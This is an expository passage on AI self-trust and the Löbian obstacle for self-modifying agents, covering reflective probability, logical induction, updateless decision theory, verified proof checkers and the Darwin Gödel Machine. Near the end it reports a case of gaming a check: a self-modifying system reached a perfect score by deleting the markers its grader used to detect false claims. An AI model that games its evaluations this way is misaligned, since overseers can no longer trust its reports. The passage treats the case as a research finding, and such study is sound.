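- Suppose P(D) is less than 1/2. Then it lies in some open interval below 1/2, so the agent is certain that P(⌜D⌝) < 1/2. It is therefore certain of D, and P(D) is 1.
- Suppose P(D) is greater than 1/2. Then the agent is certain that P(⌜D⌝) > 1/2. It is therefore certain that D is false, and P(D) is 0.
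- So P(D) is exactly 1/2. The agent is certain that P(⌜D⌝) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, but every open interval around 1/2 contains numbers on both sides of it, so the principle never makes the agent certain of D or of its negation.

If the principle used ≤ instead of <, the contradiction would return. From 1/2 ≤ P(D) ≤ 1, the agent would be certain that P(⌜D⌝) is at least 1/2, and therefore that D is false.

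The agent gives D a probability of one half, not less, so the engineer can see that D is false. For each number n, the agent is certain that P(⌜D⌝) differs from 1/2 by less than 1/n. But it isn't certain that this holds for all n, because it would then know that the difference is zero. In the models where D is true, the difference is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, much as the nonstandard number c was larger than every ordinary number.

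### Why such probabilities exist

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point of a space a set of points in the same space, and gives conditions under which some point belongs to its own set. Here the points are coherent assignments of probabilities:

1. For any coherent assignment P, collect the coherent assignments Q that describe P correctly. This means that whenever a < P(φ) < b, Q is certain of the sentence "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b".
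2. There is always at least one such Q. Take a model of T, let the symbol P stand for the actual assignment P, and give 1 to every sentence that is then true and 0 to every other.
3. A weighted average of two such assignments is another one, because both are certain of the same descriptions.
4. If a sequence of assignments approaches P, and the assignments that describe them approach Q, then Q describes P. This step needs open intervals. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do all values close enough to it.
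5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to its own set, so it describes itself correctly and satisfies the reflection principle.

The proof gives no method for finding this P, and no program could compute it even roughly. Suppose a program could compute every probability to within 1/4. Let D′ be a sentence equivalent to "the program outputs less than 1/2 for D′". T can prove what the program outputs for D′, so P(D′) is 1 if that output is less than 1/2 and 0 if it isn't. Either way, the output is wrong by at least 1/2.

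A commenter on the post *Reflection in probabilistic logic* objected that the proof doesn't show P to be definable in the agent's language, and suspected that it relied on a metalanguage. The objection is partly right. The agent has a symbol for its probabilities and accurate beliefs about them, but we prove that these probabilities exist from outside the agent's language, as Kripke did with his truth predicate.

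The agent also can't believe that its own probabilities satisfy the principle. Suppose it were certain that they are coherent and satisfy it. It could then repeat the argument about D and conclude that P(⌜D⌝) is exactly 1/2. That would make it certain that D is false, so P(D) would be 0, but we have shown that P(D) must be 1/2. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* gives the stronger result that an agent satisfying the principle cannot assign any positive probability to the conjunction of its own coherence and the principle stated in its own language. Similarly, M could be sound but could not prove its own soundness.

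### Löb's theorem with degrees of belief

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem still holds in this setting. Here □ₐφ means that P(⌜φ⌝) is at least 1 − a, so a is the amount of doubt allowed. The probabilistic version would be that if an agent can prove □ₐφ → φ for some a less than 1, then it can prove φ.

The usual proof fails at condition D3, under which anything provable is provably provable. An agent that satisfies the reflection principle knows its own probabilities only to within a margin. If it is 99.1 per cent confident of a sentence, it is certain that its confidence is at least 99 per cent, but it may not be certain that it is at least 99.1. Let L be the sentence "if I am at least 99 per cent confident of L, then φ". Because of the margin, the proof shows only that 99.1 per cent confidence in L would imply φ. To conclude L, we would need to show that 99 per cent is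 enough. A smaller margin makes this gap smaller but does not remove it.

Another proof might have avoided the gap, but Armstrong also found a counterexample. Suppose the agent knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can prove 0 ≠ 1, and it can prove that its probability for 0 ≠ 1 is above one half. So it can prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is below one half, and therefore also

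P(⌜0 = 1⌝) ≥ 1/2 → 0 = 1,

because the "if" part is false. The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would then make 0 = 1 provable. With □ in place of a probability, the corresponding sentence is equivalent to Con(T), which a consistent T can't prove.

The counterexample doesn't help M with the button, because M proves this conditional by refuting 0 = 1, and it has no refutation of SAFE. M shouldn't accept every conditional of this form either. If it is well calibrated and gives many sentences a probability of 90 per cent, about a tenth of them are false, so "if my probability for φ is at least 90 per cent, then φ" fails for those. M needs a reason to treat its later beliefs, or its successor's, as good evidence. Armstrong showed that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a reason, but Demski and colleagues point out that he didn't supply one.

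### Trusting one's later beliefs

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced logical induction, a way for a program to assign probabilities to logical sentences. The program runs a kind of market in which a share in a sentence φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. On each day n, it sets prices between 0 and 1 for finitely many sentences, and the price Pₙ(φ) is its probability for φ. Another program gradually lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

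This weakens an older standard of rationality, on which a reasoner's bets should never add up to a certain loss. Demski and colleagues explain that the older standard assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the reasoner. It is unclear what counts as knowing when a reasoner hasn't yet worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. Logical induction protects such a reasoner from certain loss only when the losing bets are easy to find.

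Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be sentences, let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be thresholds, and let f(n) be some day later than n. Roughly, if the inductor supposes on day n that its probability for φₙ will be above pₙ on day f(n), then it already gives φₙ a probability of at least about pₙ. The conditions are as follows:

- The theory must be consistent and strong enough to represent every computable function.
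- An efficient program must produce the sentences and the thresholds.
- The time needed to compute f(n) may grow no faster than a fixed power of f(n), so the inductor can tell by that day that it has arrived.
- The threshold is gradual. A later probability slightly above pₙ counts only in part, and it counts fully once it exceeds pₙ by a small chosen amount. A sharp threshold would cause trouble with sentences like D.
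- "At least about" means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows.

The proof considers what a trader could do if the inductor gave φₙ a much lower probability under this supposition. The trader could buy φₙ cheaply on day n, in a bet that counts only if the price on day f(n) is above pₙ, and then sell at that later price. Repeating this trade forever would bring unlimited profit.

If M were a logical inductor, we would like its current confidence in SAFE, given that it will be 95 per cent confident of SAFE next month, to be about 95 per cent. This is close to the engineer's inference, and M can make it about its own methods without moving to a stronger theory. But the theorem is about infinite sequences of sentences and guarantees nothing about any one sentence on a particular day. It also covers only beliefs, whereas a successor takes actions.

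### Trust as leaving the later agent alone

Demski and colleagues say that an earlier agent trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify it. This definition is relative to some range of possible modifications. An earlier agent can therefore trust a later one that it expects to do badly, as long as it thinks none of the available changes would do better. The definition can also cover people. A person trusts an AI system in this sense if they don't want to change its decisions. An AI system trusts a person who is about to shut it down if it doesn't want to interfere.

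Some agents don't trust themselves in this sense. Suppose Omega, who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for 10 dollars. On tails, it gives you 100 dollars if you would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. Before the toss, a policy of paying earns 45 dollars on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that considers only its current situation refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want to make its later self pay.

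In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In the original version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses a response only to its present observation, picking the one with the highest expected utility according to its initial probabilities. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation.

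UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory, learns that it is in the second round, and chooses again. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. UDT 1.1 chooses the policy of pressing green twice. An agent using UDT 1.0 presses red if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red in the other round.

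For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues need one assumption, policy fairness: the value of a policy depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to, so the environment doesn't reward or punish an agent for how it is built. Any policy that includes self-modification then has a counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying anything, and so has the same value. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a policy with self-modification, though it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. A single calculation settles everything in advance, so a later agent has no decisions left to make that an earlier one would need to trust. A powerful agent can't work this way, and the result falls short of the Vingean principle that an agent shouldn't need to predict its successor's choices.

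UDT 1.0 makes its decisions one at a time. Demski and colleagues assume policy coordination to show that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each response in that policy must also look at least as good, considered individually, as the actual response. This rules out cases like the two buttons. They reject this result too as an account of trust, because the agent's trust in itself is based on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

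Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from five other assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: a self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be a further self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as an action that looks identical from outside, together with the agent's giving the fixed response anyway.
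- Faith in joint argmax: suppose the later response will be whichever one belongs to the best pair of present and later responses. The agent expects this to be worth at least as much as the best pair it can now name.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the response which looks best for the later observation on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it chooses by the rule of UDT 1.0, although it need not know which actions the rule selects.

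Suppose M can solder a circuit today so that it will close a valve if it sees a red light tomorrow. By fine-grained fairness, soldering is worth as much as pretending to solder and then closing the valve anyway, which can't be worth more than the best pair of responses. By faith in joint argmax, M can do at least as well by acting today and leaving tomorrow's agent to choose its part of the best pair. By action coordination, tomorrow's agent will choose that part by following its own rule, which M already knows it will do. So soldering is never strictly better than the best action that leaves the circuit alone.

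M reaches this conclusion without knowing what it will do tomorrow, so Demski and colleagues consider the theorem a better one. They acknowledge that the limit on self-modification is severe, and they think they could relax it but not remove it, since a learning agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change. Another weakness they list is that the assumptions contain expectations about the agent's own expectations. Christiano's reflection principle could make sense of these, but only with probabilities that no program can compute.

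They also consider faith in joint argmax too strong. It requires M to know, or overestimate, how good tomorrow's choice will be before knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. In the Löbian argument, M lacked the step from "provably good" to "good". Faith in joint argmax provides a similar step, from "chosen as the best" to "as good as the best", but the theorem assumes this step.

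Demski and colleagues hope to replace such assumptions with a theory of agents that have limited time to think, and they start from logical induction. One problem is that UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs, which are nearly arbitrary for a logical inductor, so they would like the agent to act on better information whenever that is to its advantage. If Omega's coin may be biased and Omega first shows you some practice tosses, whether you should use them depends on how Omega predicts you. If Omega considers only what you would do after those particular tosses, you should use them and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11, but if it averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them. Nobody has yet stated conditions that make an agent use or ignore the results of its own thinking in this way.

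### An unreviewed follow-up

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed draft written after September 2025, is an attempt to weaken the assumptions of the third theorem by dropping logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The draft is unsigned, but it appears on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" among his projects. Its author is probably Eduard Kapelko, the only author of *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025).

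The draft first allows an error in faith in joint argmax. If M misjudges the value of tomorrow's choice by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. The draft then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the results. According to its main theorem, the agent's average preference for self-modification goes to zero, though it could still prefer to modify itself on some particular day.

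This theorem assumes that today's action carries no information about tomorrow's. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 if the agent chooses well tomorrow and 0.2 if it chooses badly, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if choosing A is a sign that the agent will choose badly tomorrow, and choosing B is a sign that it will choose well, A looks worth 0.2 and B looks worth 0.8. The draft offers a weaker alternative to this assumption, but the agent may then choose a suboptimal policy.

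The draft's other route is exploration, in which the agent tries every pair of responses infinitely often, but at a decreasing rate. The forum post *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes that its own argument for self-trust fails if the later agent sometimes explores and so doesn't always take what looks like the best action. In the new draft, these experiments are rare enough not to affect the long-run average. But a single experiment could still be dangerous, such as pressing an unsafe button, and an agent that acts only once can't use this method at all. The draft is also still limited to one changed response, and it doesn't cover a successor with beliefs of its own.

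### Heuristic estimators

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for arguments that are weaker than proof but don't depend on learning from past cases. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N, and so infinitely many in all. The same reasoning gives a wrong answer for x and x + 1, which we can correct by noticing that one of the two is always even. A heuristic estimator would be a program that takes a sentence and a set of such arguments and returns a probability, which further arguments can change. Christiano and colleagues expect this to work in many cases where proof fails, because a proof has to rule out every hidden connection between the quantities, while an estimate uses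 only the connections noticed so far. For the same reason, Gödel's theorems don't directly limit an estimator, which can give a sensible probability to a sentence that has no proof. But in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all the basic properties they wanted, so nobody could test whether one would trust itself.

Even a good estimator would protect M from its assistant less than a proof checker does. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and M estimates their sum as 0. If the assistant proves that A is 1, M should raise its estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the valid argument has moved M's estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them.

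## Whether an agent must face the obstacle

Nobody disputes Löb's theorem, but it limits M only because of three choices the designers made in setting up the problem. They require M to prove that everything its successor does will be good. They let M replace any part of itself, including the part that checks proofs, and they accept only proof as a reason for a change. Critics have questioned each choice.

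### Acting on proofs without calling them sound

A 2021 forum post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that M never needed "provable, therefore true" as a theorem. When M proves SAFE and presses the button, it already relies on its symbols describing the real button correctly, which no proof in T could establish. In the post's example, a chess program that doesn't know about castling can follow its own rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about real games. The post compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that no purely logical argument shows that our inferences about the world are reliable. On this view, every agent that acts assumes that its reasoning is sound, and this belief lies outside its logic and can be tested only by experience. If M holds that belief about T, it should also trust proofs in T from any other source, including a successor.

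The post adds that M can't turn this belief into an axiom because the result would be inconsistent, but that is true only if the axiom also asserts the soundness of the enlarged theory. T+1, which adds only the soundness of T, is consistent if T is sound. Abram Demski made this point in the comments and drew a dilemma from it. If the belief gives M the strength of T+1, M can trust agents that reason in T but not agents that share the extra belief, such as its own copy. If the belief changes none of M's inferences, M still can't approve a copy.

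One could also treat the belief as a rule of inference, which lets M infer φ once it has proved □φ. If T proves no false Σ₁ sentence, this rule adds no new theorems, because whenever T proves □φ, a proof of φ exists. The rule solves the button case, since M can go straight from the assistant's message to SAFE. But all M can prove about a successor is that if the successor takes an action, that action is provably good. M hasn't proved that any particular action is provably good, so it can't apply the rule. M needs the conditional □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem applies to that as before.

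The post's author answered with a design in which both agents hold the extra belief but accept only proofs in T. Demski replied that if M uses the extra belief to approve a successor confined to T, M is trusting a weaker reasoner, which was never a problem, and that if M is also confined to T, it can't approve the successor.

The author's final argument was that any definition of trust under which an agent can't trust itself must be faulty. Demski later conceded that he had been wrong to insist on one definition, though he still didn't understand the proposed design. But M's difficulty doesn't depend on how "trust" is defined. Its designers have told it to build nothing without a particular proof, which it can't find. They could drop that requirement, but then they would have to say what M should require instead.

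### A checker that nothing may change

The designers could prevent M from modifying its proof checker. M could then rewrite the component that suggests actions any number of times without proving anything about the new version, because every suggestion would still have to pass the same checker. The engineer's argument that the checker and the axioms are reliable would cover every version M installed, so M would never have to give that argument itself.

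This works, but M can't fix a slow checker or a mistake in the standard. M also can't use this method to build a separate machine, because building one is an action, and the checker allows an action only with a proof that the result is good. The designers could add an exception for machines that contain an identical checker. M could then copy itself without limit, but only because the designers had approved such copies in advance. It would still have no way to judge whether a different checker was just as good.

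In a thought experiment from an online exchange about MIRI's research, a robot arm bakes cakes in a box that also contains a red button. Pressing the button kills a puppy, so a flawless safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing it. The cakes are poor, so the owners let the system rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. Would the module veto a plan to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one?

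One participant answered that a module designed without self-modification in mind would keep the puppy safe but block any effective improvement. This seems too pessimistic about the sorting routine. A suitable module could check a proof that the old and new routines always give the same output. That proof doesn't depend on whether T is sound. A new planner is harder to check because it is meant to make different decisions. If the module stays, it can veto bad plans as they arise, but if the new planner comes with a new module, the old module has to judge in advance every plan the new module will let through.

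A critic with experience in verifying software made a broader objection in a related exchange. Engineers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop. They do this by choosing programs that are easy to analyse. For example, M could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. The diagram would include every path that can occur, and perhaps some that can't. Because it is finite, M can check all of it, and if no path leads to disaster, the program is safe.

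Fallenstein agreed that M can avoid programs that are hard to analyse, but saw the obstacle as a different problem. In a chain of a million agents, neither the designers nor the first agent can inspect the last one. Both have to argue that it will be safe because each agent in the chain builds only safe agents, and that argument requires trust in proofs that nobody has found yet. Fallenstein also noticed that the critic was relying on this kind of trust. The critic had suggested that M accept only rewrites that come with a proof of safety, and expected such an M to stay safe, which follows only if whatever M proves safe is safe.

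This is a good reply to the proposal to analyse each program separately. It is less effective against a fixed checker, because the designers can argue once that the checker is reliable, and that argument covers a million agents that all keep the checker.

A similar suggestion for machine learning assumes that the learning algorithm stays fixed while the system it trains becomes very capable. Demski doubted that this would avoid the problem. If nobody understands what the algorithm produces, nobody can rule out that the trained system contains agents with their own aims about self-improvement. Unlike M's fixed checker, a fixed learning algorithm also doesn't check each action.

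### Modifications that carry proofs

Amin describes a design in which even the rules for accepting changes can change. It consists of a system that can be modified, a gate that accepts or rejects modifications, and an untrusted proposer, which may be a person, a search program or a language model.

Her main example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. The interpreter at each level runs the program at the level below, and its rule for applying a function to arguments is stored as data that a program can change. In earlier systems of this kind, a program could change the rule freely, which made it very hard to prove anything about what programs would do. Amin's gate accepts a new rule only with a proof, checked by Lean, that it is a conservative extension, which roughly means that whatever already worked must keep working in the same way.

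The gate accepts a change that lets a number be used as a function. In these interpreters, (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2", so (2 3 4) means "apply 2 to 3 and 4", which normally makes no sense. Under the new rule, (2 3 4) multiplies the three numbers to give 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and no proof of conservative extension exists.

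Each gate's policy is stored one level up, and a program can change it only through the gate at that level. This resembles the hierarchy of theories in which each proves the soundness of the ones below, but Amin's system doesn't have to prove that Lean is sound, because the gate checks an actual proof before installing each change and never has to reason about proofs it hasn't seen. The engineer still has to trust Lean's logic and the small program that checks its proofs, which Amin calls the kernel.

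The policy is also much easier to check than M's standard. A conservative extension preserves old behaviour, including any mistakes, and it doesn't guarantee that the new behaviour is good. M could use the policy to replace a sorting routine, but not to approve a planner on the grounds that it makes better decisions. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

### Checkers that verify checkers

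Programmers have also used proof checkers to verify proof checkers. Each verification relies on an assumption that the verified logic can't prove, so none of them gets around Gödel's second theorem.

John Harrison's 2006 work on HOL Light makes the assumption easy to see. HOL Light is a checker for higher-order logic with a kernel of about 400 lines. Harrison used it to verify a detailed model of that kernel, leaving out the rules for definitions. HOL Light can prove the consistency of a weaker version of itself that lacks the axiom that an infinite set exists. To prove the consistency of the full logic, Harrison had to add an axiom that provides a much larger collection of sets.

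Milawa, the proof checker, accepts a replacement for itself only if the replacement proves nothing new, so its later versions are sound if the first one is. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis proved that the first version is sound, down to the machine code that runs it. They used HOL4, which has a stronger logic than Milawa's, so their result depends on the soundness of HOL4.

The MetaCoq project verified a checker for the core of Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, inside Coq itself. Its proof assumes that every computation in Coq's logic eventually stops. If Coq is consistent, it can't prove this assumption, because the assumption implies Coq's consistency. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean project aims to verify a checker for Lean that is written in Lean. Carneiro had earlier proved that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds, for each number n, the axiom that there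 are n inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar made a similar assumption so that their operating system could keep updating itself.

These projects are useful because they can find or rule out programming mistakes in a checker, which are more likely than an inconsistency in its logic. But an M that used one of these checkers would still need its designers to supply the last assumption.

### Tests in place of proofs

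Schmidhuber accepted that his Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. In practice it would have to ignore almost all of them, because nobody can write axioms that describe a realistic environment well enough to prove that new code will be useful in it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, drops the requirement of proof. It keeps an archive of programs that use a language model to write and edit code. In each round, it selects a program, which analyses its own failures and changes its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Over repeated rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model and the procedure for selecting programs and maintaining the archive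 did not change.

Löb's theorem doesn't limit this method, because a test score is an observation and involves no claim that whatever is provable is true. The score is evidence that the new version is better at tasks like those in the test. It is weaker evidence about other tasks, and weaker still about behaviour that the test doesn't measure. When a system tries many changes and keeps those that score highest, some will have scored well partly by luck.

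A change that makes M press a dangerous button on one occasion in a hundred still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests. To keep the total risk from a hundred changes below 1 per cent, the designers would need the risk from each to be about one in ten thousand. To be 95 per cent confident of that, they would need each change to pass about 30,000 tests. For a billion changes, each would need to pass about 300 billion. These figures assume that the tests resemble the situations M will face later.

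The tested system may also pass without doing what the test is meant to check for. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program needed to detect false claims.

A more thorough test is to run the successor in simulation first, as Ben Goertzel proposed in his GOLEM design. This works well if the successor's task is short and the simulation is accurate, but M can't simulate the whole future of a faster successor. A proof about all the successor's actions could cover the cases that M can't simulate, if its axioms describe them correctly. If the axioms describe the button wrongly, even a valid proof of SAFE gives no protection, whereas a test on the real button might reveal the mistake.

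### People trust themselves

People make plans that depend on their own later decisions without proving that their reasoning is sound. The critic who defended program analysis took this as a sign that the obstacle would not matter for AI either. Human reasoning seemed to him so far from running into the limits set by Gödel's and Löb's theorems that the theorems were a strange place to start.

But these theorems apply to human beings too. Suppose the mathematical statements the engineer would ever accept are exactly the theorems of some consistent theory E that contains PA. Then she will never accept the arithmetical sentence Con(E). She may well believe that her opinions are consistent, but if someone showed her a program that lists E's axioms, she could not both recognise them as her own and conclude that E is consistent. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 against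 J. R. Lucas, who had argued that Gödel's theorem shows minds to be superior to machines. Whiteley's example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can assert without difficulty.

The engineer can trust M's theory because she accepts more than M does. She believes that T is sound, perhaps because accepting T commits her to that, but T doesn't prove this. But her position is no better than M's when she considers everything she believes. Most people don't accept the soundness schema for their own beliefs, because they expect some of them to be false. They rely on themselves anyway, because they think they are right often enough and can correct some of their mistakes.

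The human example therefore shows that an agent can function without the principle that M lacks, but not that the human substitute is reliable enough for an agent that keeps rewriting itself. Fallenstein asked the critic to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to become far more intelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the emulation to lose its values, stop functioning, or realise that ordinary reasoning couldn't justify so many changes and give most of them up. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to get enough confidence in each change. The critic thought some other kind of reasoning, closer to the human kind, would probably be safe enough and not subject to Löb's theorem. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely, and asked how anyone would find such reasoning.

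Neither of them could test these expectations. Fallenstein's argument is also weaker if most changes are like the sorting routine, since M can prove that such changes are harmless without trusting its own theory in general.

Christiano drew a different conclusion from the human example. People seem able to reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs correspond to reality, and no formal framework captured that reasoning. If people really can do this, there is something left to discover. He was content with any method that gives an agent justified beliefs about its own decisions, whether or not it relies on proof.

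### Why Demski left the Löbian approach

Demski defended the obstacle against the 2021 post, but he has since lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. This is mainly because results about probability seem strong enough to him, and their solutions look less suspicious than the logical ones. He also thinks maximising expected value describes an agent better than a requirement to prove every action safe. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, show that its successors keep them under reasonable assumptions, and examine what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong. The tiling theorems he published with colleagues in 2025 are of this kind, though they rely on strong assumptions.

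He still expects reasoning like Löb's to be important when agents cooperate, as in Critch's result about programs that read each other's code. For that purpose he hopes to replace Löb's theorem with a result called Payor's lemma:

*If T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.*

The proof is shorter than Löb's:

1. T ⊢ φ → (□φ → φ), by logic alone.
2. T ⊢ □φ → □(□φ → φ), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. T ⊢ □φ → φ, from line 2 and the assumption.
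4. T ⊢ □(□φ → φ), from line 3 by D1.
5. T ⊢ φ, from line 4 and the assumption.

Suppose φ states that two agents both cooperate, and each agent cooperates if it can prove □φ → φ, which says that if their cooperation is provable, they do cooperate. T can prove from the agents' programs that if □φ → φ is provable, both cooperate. This is the assumption of the lemma, so T proves φ, and the two agents will cooperate if they have enough time to search for proofs.

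The proof needs D2, but it doesn't need a self-referential sentence or D3, the condition that failed when Armstrong replaced provability with probability. D2 also becomes weaker for probabilities, because an agent that is 90 per cent confident of φ → ψ and 90 per cent confident of φ may be only 80 per cent confident of ψ.
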